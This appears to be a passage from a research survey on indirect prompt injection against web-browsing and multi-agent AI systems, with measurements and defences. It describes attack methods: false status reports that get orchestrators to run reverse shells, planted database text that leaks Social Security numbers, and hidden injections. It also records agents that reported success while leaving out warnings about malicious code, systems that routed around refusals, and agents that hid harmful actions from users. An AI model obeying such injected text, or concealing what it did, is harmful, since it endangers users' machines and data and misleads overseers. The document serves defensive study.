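*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often injections appear on real websites. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That portion covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers.

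The search produced 31,206 matches. Many were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the matches by hand, judging similar ones in groups. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of these, 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages came from Common Crawl, which is about one page in 124,000.

About 70% of the confirmed injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Site owners also hid most of the injections they placed in ordinary page elements, for instance by making the text nearly the same colour as the background. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited these pages in January 2026, a human visitor could see only 236 injections.

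About half of the injections (7,887) were in HTTP headers. An agent like WebSurfer would not pass these on because its replies leave out headers. They make more sense as messages to scrapers, which collect pages in bulk and were the most common target in the study. Injections in metadata and low-contrast text are more relevant to WebSurfer because its replies can include both.

Site operators wrote 78.4% of the injections. Another 20.1% were in material that sites host for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and similar user contributions. Injections through customer reviews, as in the laptop example, were therefore rare in this collection. They may be more common elsewhere, since Common Crawl has limited coverage of social media and pages behind a login.

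Many of the operators were defending their sites. Khodayari and colleagues assigned 4,093 injections to data protection, which includes attempts to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work. They classified 3,096 as attempts to expose automated visitors, for example by getting an AI system to include a telltale phrase in a job application. An injection could belong to more than one category.

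Disruption was the largest category, with 8,894 injections, most of which tried to make a model produce nonsense. The study classes them as offensive, but a site operator trying to spoil a scraper's output might well see them as self-defence. Another 1,521 injections promoted a product, website or person.

Few of the injections had aims that would make an executor especially dangerous. The researchers found 157 attempts to trigger database or system commands, and 13 to extract secrets or a system's standing instructions. A single such injection could still do serious damage if it reached an agent with enough access.

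These counts are a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses injections with unfamiliar or disguised wording and those in most other languages, and this one did not examine text inside images. It would also miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. A careful attacker has good reason to hide injections in all these ways, so the study probably represents crude and openly defensive injections better than serious attacks.

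The injections it did find tend to last. Among the Common Crawl pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. They also cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

### How often models followed them

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100 injections with different wording and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read all the responses.

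The plain-text format removed the page's markup, the HTML format kept it, and the raw response also included the headers. The snapshot described the page as a browser had rendered it, including some of its structure.

| Page format | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

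Models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6% of the total. The highest rate for any group was 8%, among models with up to 8 billion parameters reading plain text. The other groups had rates between 2.4% and 3.4% on plain text.

Khodayari and colleagues think structure helps because it reveals that a passage was hidden. A model that reads the HTML can see that a sentence was in a comment or in text one pixel high, whereas in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article. HTML and raw responses were often too long for a model's context window, and a model that fails to answer can't follow an injection, but excluding the failed trials would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. Snapshots rarely caused failures and also had a rate of 1.1%, so structure does seem to offer some protection.

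This matters for a system like Magentic-One because WebSurfer converts pages to plain text in its reports. The other agents also receive a screenshot, which may help if their models can read images, but it shows only the part of the page in view and none of the markup.

The two closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of their trials, compared with 4.8% for the smallest models. In six cases, a model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

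The low success rates are a poor estimate of the danger to a multi-agent system. The injections were fixed texts aimed at any AI system that read them, and AutoDojo's results show that attacks adapted to their target can succeed where fixed ones fail. The trials also tested single models on one summarising task, without tools or other agents. Khodayari and colleagues caution that rates for other tasks could be higher or lower, and they did not test whether an injection that altered a summary would affect an agent's later actions.

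## How a page read by one agent changes what the others do

An injection that alters one agent's summary of a page may also change what the other agents do next. Triedman and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can lead to an attacker's program running on the user's computer, even though the agent that read the page could not run programs itself.

### How a false status report leads to an action

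The attack exploits the same flexibility that helped in the laptop task, where the orchestrator departed from its plan because of a status report from WebSurfer. A hostile page can contain text that passes for such a report, such as a false error message with a supposed fix. When the browser agent accurately relays this text, the orchestrator receives it as a teammate's report of an obstacle and a way around it. If the fix involves running code, the orchestrator hands the task to the executor.

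No agent in this chain has to depart from its role. The browser agent describes a page, the orchestrator deals with a setback, and the executor runs what it receives. Triedman and colleagues describe the effect as laundering, because the attacker's request reaches the executor as an instruction from the orchestrator, the one agent it is supposed to obey. The compiler at Tymshare, by contrast, received the name of the billing file directly from the user who typed it.

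Their formal definition uses an action trace, which is the ordered list of actions that the agents take during a run. The output of each action helps determine which agent acts next and what it does. If *d′* is the hostile page and *Aₙ* is the agent that reads it, a hijacked run looks like this:

*A₁* → *A₂* → … → *Aₙ*(*d′*) → attack trace

Everything up to *Aₙ* is ordinary work on the user's request. From then on, the definition requires the actions to be the ones the attacker wanted until the end of the run. The attacker doesn't need to control or even know the earlier steps, as long as some agent eventually reads the page.

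### Experiments with hostile web pages

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent (Magentic-One, Selector and Round Robin), CrewAI with its default orchestrator, and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter, which runs code in a notebook. They used four models current in 2024, but ran CrewAI with only the two OpenAI models because the Gemini models did not work with it.

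In the main web test, the user asked the system to look at a page, and the page led it to download a file. The attack succeeded if the system then ran the attacker's program, which would have opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the user's machine. The researchers altered the executor so that it recorded the attempt and stopped. They ran each combination of three styles of false report and two wordings of the user's request ten times, for a total of 60 runs for each model in each system.

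| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injection templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper's headline range of 45% to 64% comes from averages across models, but only CrewAI's average matches the per-model figures. The four Magentic-One figures, for example, average about 67%, but the paper prints 58%. The per-model figures are the ones to use.

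Under Round Robin, the executor gets a turn whether or not anybody chooses it, which explains the initially surprising results. A page cannot change the order of turns, but the fixed order gives no protection if the executor will run whatever code appears in the shared conversation.

When agents broadcast to one another, an attack can also succeed without a decision by an orchestrator. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this in AIOS-AutoGen, where a malicious search agent asked all the other agents to unlock the user's front door and the smart-lock agent complied. The paper reports that text planted in search results can make a benign search agent start the same chain of events.

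The last column of the table gives the results for three injection templates from earlier research, which almost never got the systems to run the program. These results are too narrow to support Triedman and colleagues' conclusion that hijacking exploits a weakness that indirect prompt injection does not reach, because well-known fixed templates are weak attacks. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections against seven newer agents succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, but success rose to between 31% and 95% when the attacker could revise the text over as many as 64 attempts. The near-zero rate for the old templates shows that the false reports were much better attacks, but it is little evidence of how the same systems would cope with a well-made injection of another kind.

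When the user openly asked for the malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts when the request came from a page. GPT-4o-mini refused 86% of direct requests and ran the program in 6%. The gap may arise partly because a direct request makes the harmful purpose obvious, whereas an agent told to run a file need not look inside it. The Gemini models never refused direct requests and ran the program in about 40% of them, so their results are weaker evidence that passing the request through other agents made the difference.

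The attack was sometimes about as reliable as the systems' normal work. Averaged over the systems, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a harmless page in 86% of attempts, and in Magentic-One it ran the attacker's program in 88%. Other versions of the attack succeeded less often. When a single page held both the false report and the program, AutoGen's success rates ranged from 0% to 37%. When the page was only a picture of the text, they ranged from 25% to 37% with GPT-4o and from 42% to 65% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

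Stealing data took more steps than opening a shell and failed more often. Triedman and colleagues tested it only in CrewAI, where the system had to assemble a profile of the user, download a program for sending it, and send it. Data theft through a web page succeeded 27% of the time when every role used GPT-4o and 3% when every role used GPT-4o-mini. The reverse shell succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o.

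### Refusals and warnings that did not stop the system

In some runs, an agent recognised the danger but the system carried out the attack anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the executor ran it. AutoGen's executor contains no language model, so the comment could not have affected it.

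In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the attacker's code was malicious and wrote warnings next to it. But it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the problem, and the orchestrator told it to run the code. In the CrewAI run with the dummy file, described earlier, the system also reasoned that running the unknown file might be unsafe, and it created the dummy while working out a safe way to read files. It then used that method on the attacker's file and ran the program.

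These are individual cases, and Triedman and colleagues don't say how common they were. They do fit the way an orchestrator works. It treats one agent's refusal much like a missing software library, as an obstacle that another agent may be able to get past. A warning has an effect only if it appears in the report the orchestrator reads and the orchestrator gives it more weight than finishing the task.

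Newer orchestrators often act on a risky response from one sub-agent despite contrary evidence from another. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each orchestrator four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal. They tested 16 combinations of models and agent software, including the 2026 models GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on that response 72.0% of the time on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100% across combinations. When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

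Some of these tasks involved injected web pages. But the test itself assigned the risky goal, so the figures measure what happens after one agent has gone wrong, not how often a page would cause that.

### Injections that copy themselves

In Triedman and colleagues' attack, the orchestrator rephrases the attacker's request and passes it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an earlier paper, describes injections that spread like a computer virus by making each agent repeat them to the next. In its data-theft test, an agent that read a document or web page passed the injection to an agent with database access, which added private records to it. A coding agent then wrote a program to send the records out.

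One study tested prompt injections on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in systems whose agents saw either the whole message history or only part of it. Partial histories reduced the success of self-copying injections by about 20%, and injections that did not copy themselves often failed to get past the second agent. When agents saw the full history, copying was less important, and in data theft with more than three agents it slightly reduced success because it gave every agent an extra task. GPT-4o ignored the injections more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but when it followed them it carried out the attacker's task more accurately.

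### A database entry that leaked private records

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) studied an attack on a system with a safeguard that most earlier experiments lacked. The hostile text entered through a database, not a web page, but its effects spread between agents in a similar way.

The system had an orchestrator, a database agent that turned questions into SQL queries, and a notification agent that sent emails. The database held a public table of employees and a private table with their Social Security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when the user had permission to see it. The attacker had no such permission, so he could not get the numbers by typing requests into the system himself.

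The attacker planted text in a field of the public table and waited for a user with more access. Suppose a manager asks which department an employee works in. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer and follows it, using the manager's permission to fetch the private numbers. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them, and the notification agent sends them to the attacker. The access control worked as designed, because the manager was entitled to see the data.

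The experiment leaves open how the attacker would get text into the database. Naik and colleagues mention one possibility, a customer complaint that company software files automatically. If the complaint came through a form on the company's website, text from the web would reach the agents without any of them opening a page.

The researchers wrote ten attacks, each with one version for an attacker who knew how the database was organised and one for an attacker who didn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the right numbers reached the right address. The table shows the results for the medium-sized database. Each entry is based on 500 runs.

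| Model | Attacker knew the database's structure | Attacker did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 in 4 | 1 in 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 in 17 | 1 in 20 |
| o4-mini | None | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None |

The size of the database made no consistent difference to these rates. The rates are averages over ten attacks of varying quality, so an attacker who had found the best one would do better.

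One attack on o4-mini succeeded on the smallest database, which left Claude Sonnet 4 as the only model to resist all 3,000 attempts. In its logs, Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious. However, its resistance depended on the attacker's goal. In a variant without a notification agent, the attacker wanted the private numbers copied into the public table. The wording was otherwise almost the same, but the attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4 about once in every 9 to 12 attempts if the attacker knew the database's structure. Naik and colleagues hypothesise that the model had learned in training to recognise phishing, which a strange email address would bring to mind.

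Another experiment used different models in different roles. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the agents below it, between 1 in 16 and 1 in 6 attacks succeeded. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so the stronger model had nothing suspicious to detect. With the roles reversed, most test conditions produced no successful attacks, and the highest rate was 1 in 84. At least for this pair, the choice of model mattered much more for the agents reading the hostile text than for the orchestrator.

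### What a rate of 1 in 500 means

Naik and colleagues warn that low success rates can mislead. They estimate that at a rate of 1 in 500, a company of 100 people could leak sensitive data within five days. They don't give the calculation, but the figures imply that each person asks the system one question a day, which makes 500 questions and one expected leak in five days.

When one leak is expected in 500 questions, the chance of at least one is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 95% after about 1,500 questions, or 15 days.

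The estimate also assumes that every question leads the database agent to the planted text and that everyone who asks can access the private table. If only ten of the 100 employees had that access, the expected time to a leak would rise from five days to 50. If all 100 had it and each asked ten questions a day, the time would fall to half a day. For weaker models, the paper puts the time in minutes. With 100 questions spread over an eight-hour day, a model that leaked data on 1 question in 4 would do so after about 20 minutes.

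The rate is uncertain. It matches the one successful attack on o4-mini in a set of 500 runs, but the other 2,500 runs with that model produced none. The same calculation over all 3,000 runs gives 30 days.

Staff might also notice a problem, because the planted text interfered with ordinary answers. On the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered 92% of questions correctly without an attack and about 62% with one. Even so, the attacker plants the text once, and every later question gives it another chance to work.

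### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Triedman and colleagues' web experiment on models from 2026. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey, still relies on their GPT-4o figures. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests multi-agent systems, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, against 1,356 attacks, but only with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model. It is therefore unknown how often a false status report on a web page would get a current system to run an attacker's code.

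The closest test on the web is in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which used CrewAI and a different attack involving a series of hostile sites. The attack compromised the system in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude 4.6. But in the standard version of the test, the Claude 4.6 agent still visited at least the first hostile site and disclosed its role in the team in every run.

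*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents can each be secure and still form an insecure system. It also reports tests on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents under an orchestrator. Without any added defence, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Current models also resisted most injections in a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), where the attack success rate was between 0.5% and 8.5% for every model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution, however, that their own attacks did not adapt to the target. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, so its low rate may partly reflect a reluctance to do anything in the test environment.

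Web content can influence agents' reports even when it contains no instructions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested open-source systems that search the web and write reports. They simulated a short addition to a single public page, such as a Reddit comment recommending an invented restaurant. When a search returned the altered text, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned whatever it promoted. This is outcome manipulation, since the agents carried out the steps they would have taken anyway.

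*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) provides the best evidence that passing text between agents still weakens current systems. Wang and Mannby had two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, answer questions about 180 invented facts from a store of files. They planted forged records among the genuine ones. A careful reader could detect the forgeries because each was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that all the genuine records had.

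The most elaborate set of forgeries misled Claude Code's orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, on 1 of the 180 facts when it searched the files itself, and on 75 when it had to rely on a sub-agent running the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, a forged expert note never misled GPT-5.6-sol when it read the files itself, but the system gave the forged answer on 44 facts when GPT-5.6-terra did the reading. The errors almost disappeared when the sub-agent was the same model as the orchestrator, with none in Claude Code and one in Codex. Delegating the reading therefore caused many errors only when the sub-agent was a weaker model than the orchestrator.

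In Claude Code's logs, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line every time it opened the forged files itself, but Haiku 4.5 reported the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. The system gave the forged answer 64% of the time when the report omitted the problem and 22% of the time when the report included it, so the orchestrator also contributed to the failures. With the forged expert note, however, omitting the warning made no clear difference to the result.

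These were wrong answers taken from files, and no agent ran an attacker's code. Wang and Mannby also prevented Claude Code's orchestrator from opening the files after it had delegated the search, although in normal use it could have checked them. A different forgery misled GPT-5.6-sol, a strong model, on 172 of the 180 facts even when it did the reading itself. Planted text that gave the reader an explicit instruction failed in every system where Wang and Mannby tried it. The forgeries that worked contained no instructions and looked like ordinary records.

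## Training models to resist injected instructions, and marking or filtering what they read

The most direct defence is to make the model that reads a web page better at ignoring injected instructions. A developer can train the model to do this, mark the untrusted text, repeat the user's task after that text, or have a second model remove injected instructions from the page first. None of these methods requires rearranging the agents, so a developer could add them to a system like Magentic-One fairly easily. But they still rely on a model to decide which instructions to follow, and it can decide wrongly.

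### Ranking the sources of instructions

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then tool results, including web pages. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent. After training, the model still takes a tagged conversation as input and produces an ordinary reply or tool call.

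In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models that had this kind of training. They delivered the injected text as a tool result so that the ranking applied. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. In SEP, which adds an unrelated instruction to the data in everyday text tasks, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%.

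SEP's added instructions are mostly harmless, whereas AgentDojo's call for damaging actions. One likely explanation is that the models are better at spotting harmful requests than at respecting the ranking. That would be a serious weakness in a multi-agent system, where a page can present an attacker's program as the routine fix for an error.

### Training a preference for the user's request

*SecAlign* (2024) uses preference training to teach a model to resist injection. Developers already use this kind of training to make models more helpful, and it usually requires people to judge which of two answers is better. *SecAlign* doesn't need those judgments, because the answer to the user's request is always better than the answer to the injected instruction.

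Each training example has three parts. Suppose the user asks for a recipe and the data names an omelette. The trainers insert an unrelated question about the history of yoga into the data, and the whole input becomes *x*. The preferred answer, *y*₊, is the omelette recipe, and the rejected answer, *y*₋, is about yoga. Training then minimises this loss:

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] )

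In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely and the yoga answer less likely, compared with the original model.

When Chen and colleagues applied the first version to Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, its utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. During training, the injected instruction had always come at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, so the model returned an empty reply.

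Meta-SecAlign places about half of the insertions at the start of the data. It also takes both answers from the model itself, because the older dataset's answers came from an outdated OpenAI model and pulled the trained model towards a different style. With both changes, AgentDojo utility rose from 59.8% to 84.5% and attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. The rise in utility is peculiar to this model, which had often looped or failed to produce a usable tool call before the training. For Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model from Alibaba, utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6% and attack success from 26.7% to 2.2%.

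The training examples contained no web browsing, but the resistance carried over to it. In WASP, a test of web agents, the 70B model began to follow an injection in 20.2% of runs before the training and 1.2% after it. Attackers achieved their final goal in 2.4% of runs before the training and in none after it. Utility fell from 62.2% to 59.5%.

The 70B model did much worse against an attack that used the model's internal calculations to search for effective text. That attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection remains unsolved. They did not test injections that reinforce one another across several messages, which agents that share a conversation could well encounter.

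The method also depends on the software identifying untrusted text and putting it in a separate role. In a system like Magentic-One, text from a web page may reappear in the orchestrator's instructions to Coder. If the developer labelled those instructions as trusted, the training would give no protection against them, but labelling them as untrusted data would lead Coder to ignore instructions it needs to do its job, as it was trained to do.

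### Marking the text and repeating the task

Spotlighting marks untrusted text to help a model distinguish it from instructions. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version in which software puts each tool result between special symbols and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. The model still receives every word of the page. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside hardened system prompts and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

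With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, spotlighting reduced the success rate of the strongest fixed attack from 42.5% to 32.1%. On another test, InjecAgent, it did not help a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, resist the stronger attack, whose success rate went from 37.8% to 38.5%. These weak results fit Ye and colleagues' findings about role tags, since the symbols it adds are another kind of tag and may have equally little effect on models.

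Another simple method, often called sandwich prompting, repeats the user's request after each tool result to remind the model of its task. On AgentDojo, this reduced the strongest fixed attack's success rate to 21.8% and raised utility from 81.4% to 82.5%, probably because the reminder also helps when no one is attacking. However, the injected instruction stays in the input, and the reminder contains no warning against actions beyond the task.

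The developer also has to decide whose request to repeat to a worker agent. In the laptop task, the orchestrator's request to Coder already contained the mistaken two-year warranty, so repeating it would only have reinforced the mistake. The user's original request would be a safer reminder, but it doesn't include the length of the warranty.

### Filtering the page first

DataFilter is a separate model that removes suspected injections from a page before the main model reads it. It takes the user's request as well as the untrusted text because some instructions belong in the data, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. When Wang and colleagues left the request out in an early experiment, the filter stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by deleting nearly everything that looked like an instruction, including material the user needed.

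To build the filter, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 19,000 ordinary text tasks. They used each task once clean and three times with an injection added at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle. The correct output was always the data without the injection. After deleting an injection, early versions sometimes continued the text with invented material, so the researchers included examples that ended abruptly to teach the filter to stop there. Because the filter rewrites the whole text, it could also make copying errors, such as changing a price.

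The table compares the methods on AgentDojo. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose model to find injections, then deletes them. The first two columns of figures are for GPT-4o. The last column comes from a separate test in which an attacking model had details of the system and its defence and kept revising its attack text.

| Defence | Success of the strongest fixed attack | Utility without an attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
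|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 32.1% | 77.3% | 99% |
| Repeating the task | 21.8% | 82.5% | 95% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 72.2% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% | 83% |

Attackers who adapt to a filter do much better than those in fixed tests. Results also vary widely between fixed tests, and DataFilter did far worse against PIArena's simple direct attack. Wang and colleagues describe their adaptive attacker as an unrealistic worst case, and most real attackers will know less about their target.

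Wang and colleagues estimate that the filter adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to each AgentDojo task, but it has to run every time new text arrives. It also works poorly when the user's request is very long, so the developer may have to supply a shorter one.

DataFilter would probably not have removed the customer's complaint about the laptop warranty, because the complaint contained no instruction and was relevant to the request. It would probably keep forged records like those in Wang and Mannby's experiment for the same reasons. DataFilter also cleans only text, so WebSurfer's screenshots would reach the models unchanged. A developer can also put filters between agents, but these have the same difficulty recognising false statements.

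### A public competition

The designers of published defences usually choose the attacks used to test them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* instead reports on a public competition in which the security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition also included Meta-SecAlign's 70B model.

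The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each began partway through a conversation, and the participant filled in a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely have this much information, and having it raised the participants' success rates.

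Another rule lowered the rates. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply hid from the user that anything had gone wrong. The second condition was included because many people read only the final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment test. For Claude Opus 4.5 that share was about 24%, which implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts, compared with the 0.5% that also passed the concealment test. For a bank transfer, the higher figure is more relevant because the money is gone whether or not the agent mentions it.

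The rates also count every attempt, including those participants never submitted for judging, and average out large differences between scenarios. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. A model's family was a better predictor of its resistance. Attacks that worked on resistant models also tended to work on others. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

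### What the developers report

The models in the competition are now about a year old. Developers publish newer figures in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks, but they use different tests and different safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that scan web pages for injections.

Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 and the extension's safeguards on, about 1% of attacks succeeded, a rate that PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk. By April 2026, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did better with safeguards off. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results, gives its browser attack success rate as 0.68%, or one success in 148.

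The system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports an even lower rate. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That figure does not separate the model's own resistance from the effect of any safeguards around it. The sample is also too small to establish that the rate is close to zero. If the true rate were 2.3%, 129 independent trials would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes.

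Anthropic has published newer cards since July. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, reports further improvement against indirect injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for Fable 5.2, which again has a section on the subject.

OpenAI's figures are higher than Anthropic's, but the two cannot be compared directly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average injection success rates from August 2026 of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The injections in those tests could arrive through emails, files and code as well as web pages. OpenAI has called prompt injection an open challenge for browser agents.

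In a comparable browser test by Chen and colleagues, attackers achieved their final goal in 1.2% of WASP runs against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which predates Gemini 4. The test used Google's commercial service, so any safeguards built into that service may have contributed to the result.

These results show real progress, and they fit the low rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in the multi-agent version of AgentDojo. But they mostly measure one model reading a page itself, and a developer may give that work to a cheaper model that is less resistant.

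### Who bears the harm

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces StakeBench, which uses a simulated online shop to examine who is harmed when an attack works, something a single success rate does not show. The attacker could change only reviews, ratings and the information that sellers provide. The 264 test cases covered harm to users, such as unwanted purchases and leaked personal details; to sellers, such as distorted reviews and malicious cancellations; and to the shop's platform, such as actions that bypass its procedures.

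The researchers ran two web agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 3,168 runs under attack in total. Indirect injections succeeded between 41.67% and 68.59% of the time. Attacks on sellers succeeded most often. Attacks on users succeeded in about half the runs but mostly left the requested task intact, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would often miss the attack.

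One attack can also harm several parties. In the laptop task, a planted review might steer the agent to an acceptable laptop. The user would lose little, but a competing seller would lose a sale and the shop's rankings would become less trustworthy. Every indirect attack on a user or seller in StakeBench also involved some harm to the platform.

GPT-5's results varied widely between tests. Chen and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on it in WASP, while StakeBench's indirect attacks succeeded at least 41.67% of the time with either model. The agents' software differed, and StakeBench found that an attack's success depended partly on how closely its goal matched what the user wanted. An agent that is already shopping may fail to recognise another shopping action as hostile.

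### How a small rate grows with exposure

The earlier estimate for a database that leaked records once in 500 questions used a formula that works for any success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The next table shows the formula's results for the lowest and highest rates in the competition, the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, and a hypothetical rate of 0.1%.

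| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 2.94% | 25.8% | 94.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Each injection the system reads is one attempt, so there are usually far fewer attempts than pages read. At Khodayari and colleagues' rate of one affected page in 124,000, a system reading 1,000 random pages a day would encounter an injection about every four months. An attacker who plants text in the reviews of a popular laptop could reach shopping agents much more often.

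The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Suppose an agent always falls for an attack in 1% of scenarios and never in the others. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, but repeating the attack in the same scenario never changes the outcome. After 1,000 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has still succeeded in only 1% of them, while the formula predicts success in nearly all.

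Published results fall between these extremes. On one benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Mythos Preview rose from 0.6% after one attempt to 4.8% after 100, whereas the formula predicts about 45%. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula predicts that the rate would pass 78.6% within ten attempts. Safeguards lowered the rate by the 200th attempt, but only to 57.1%.

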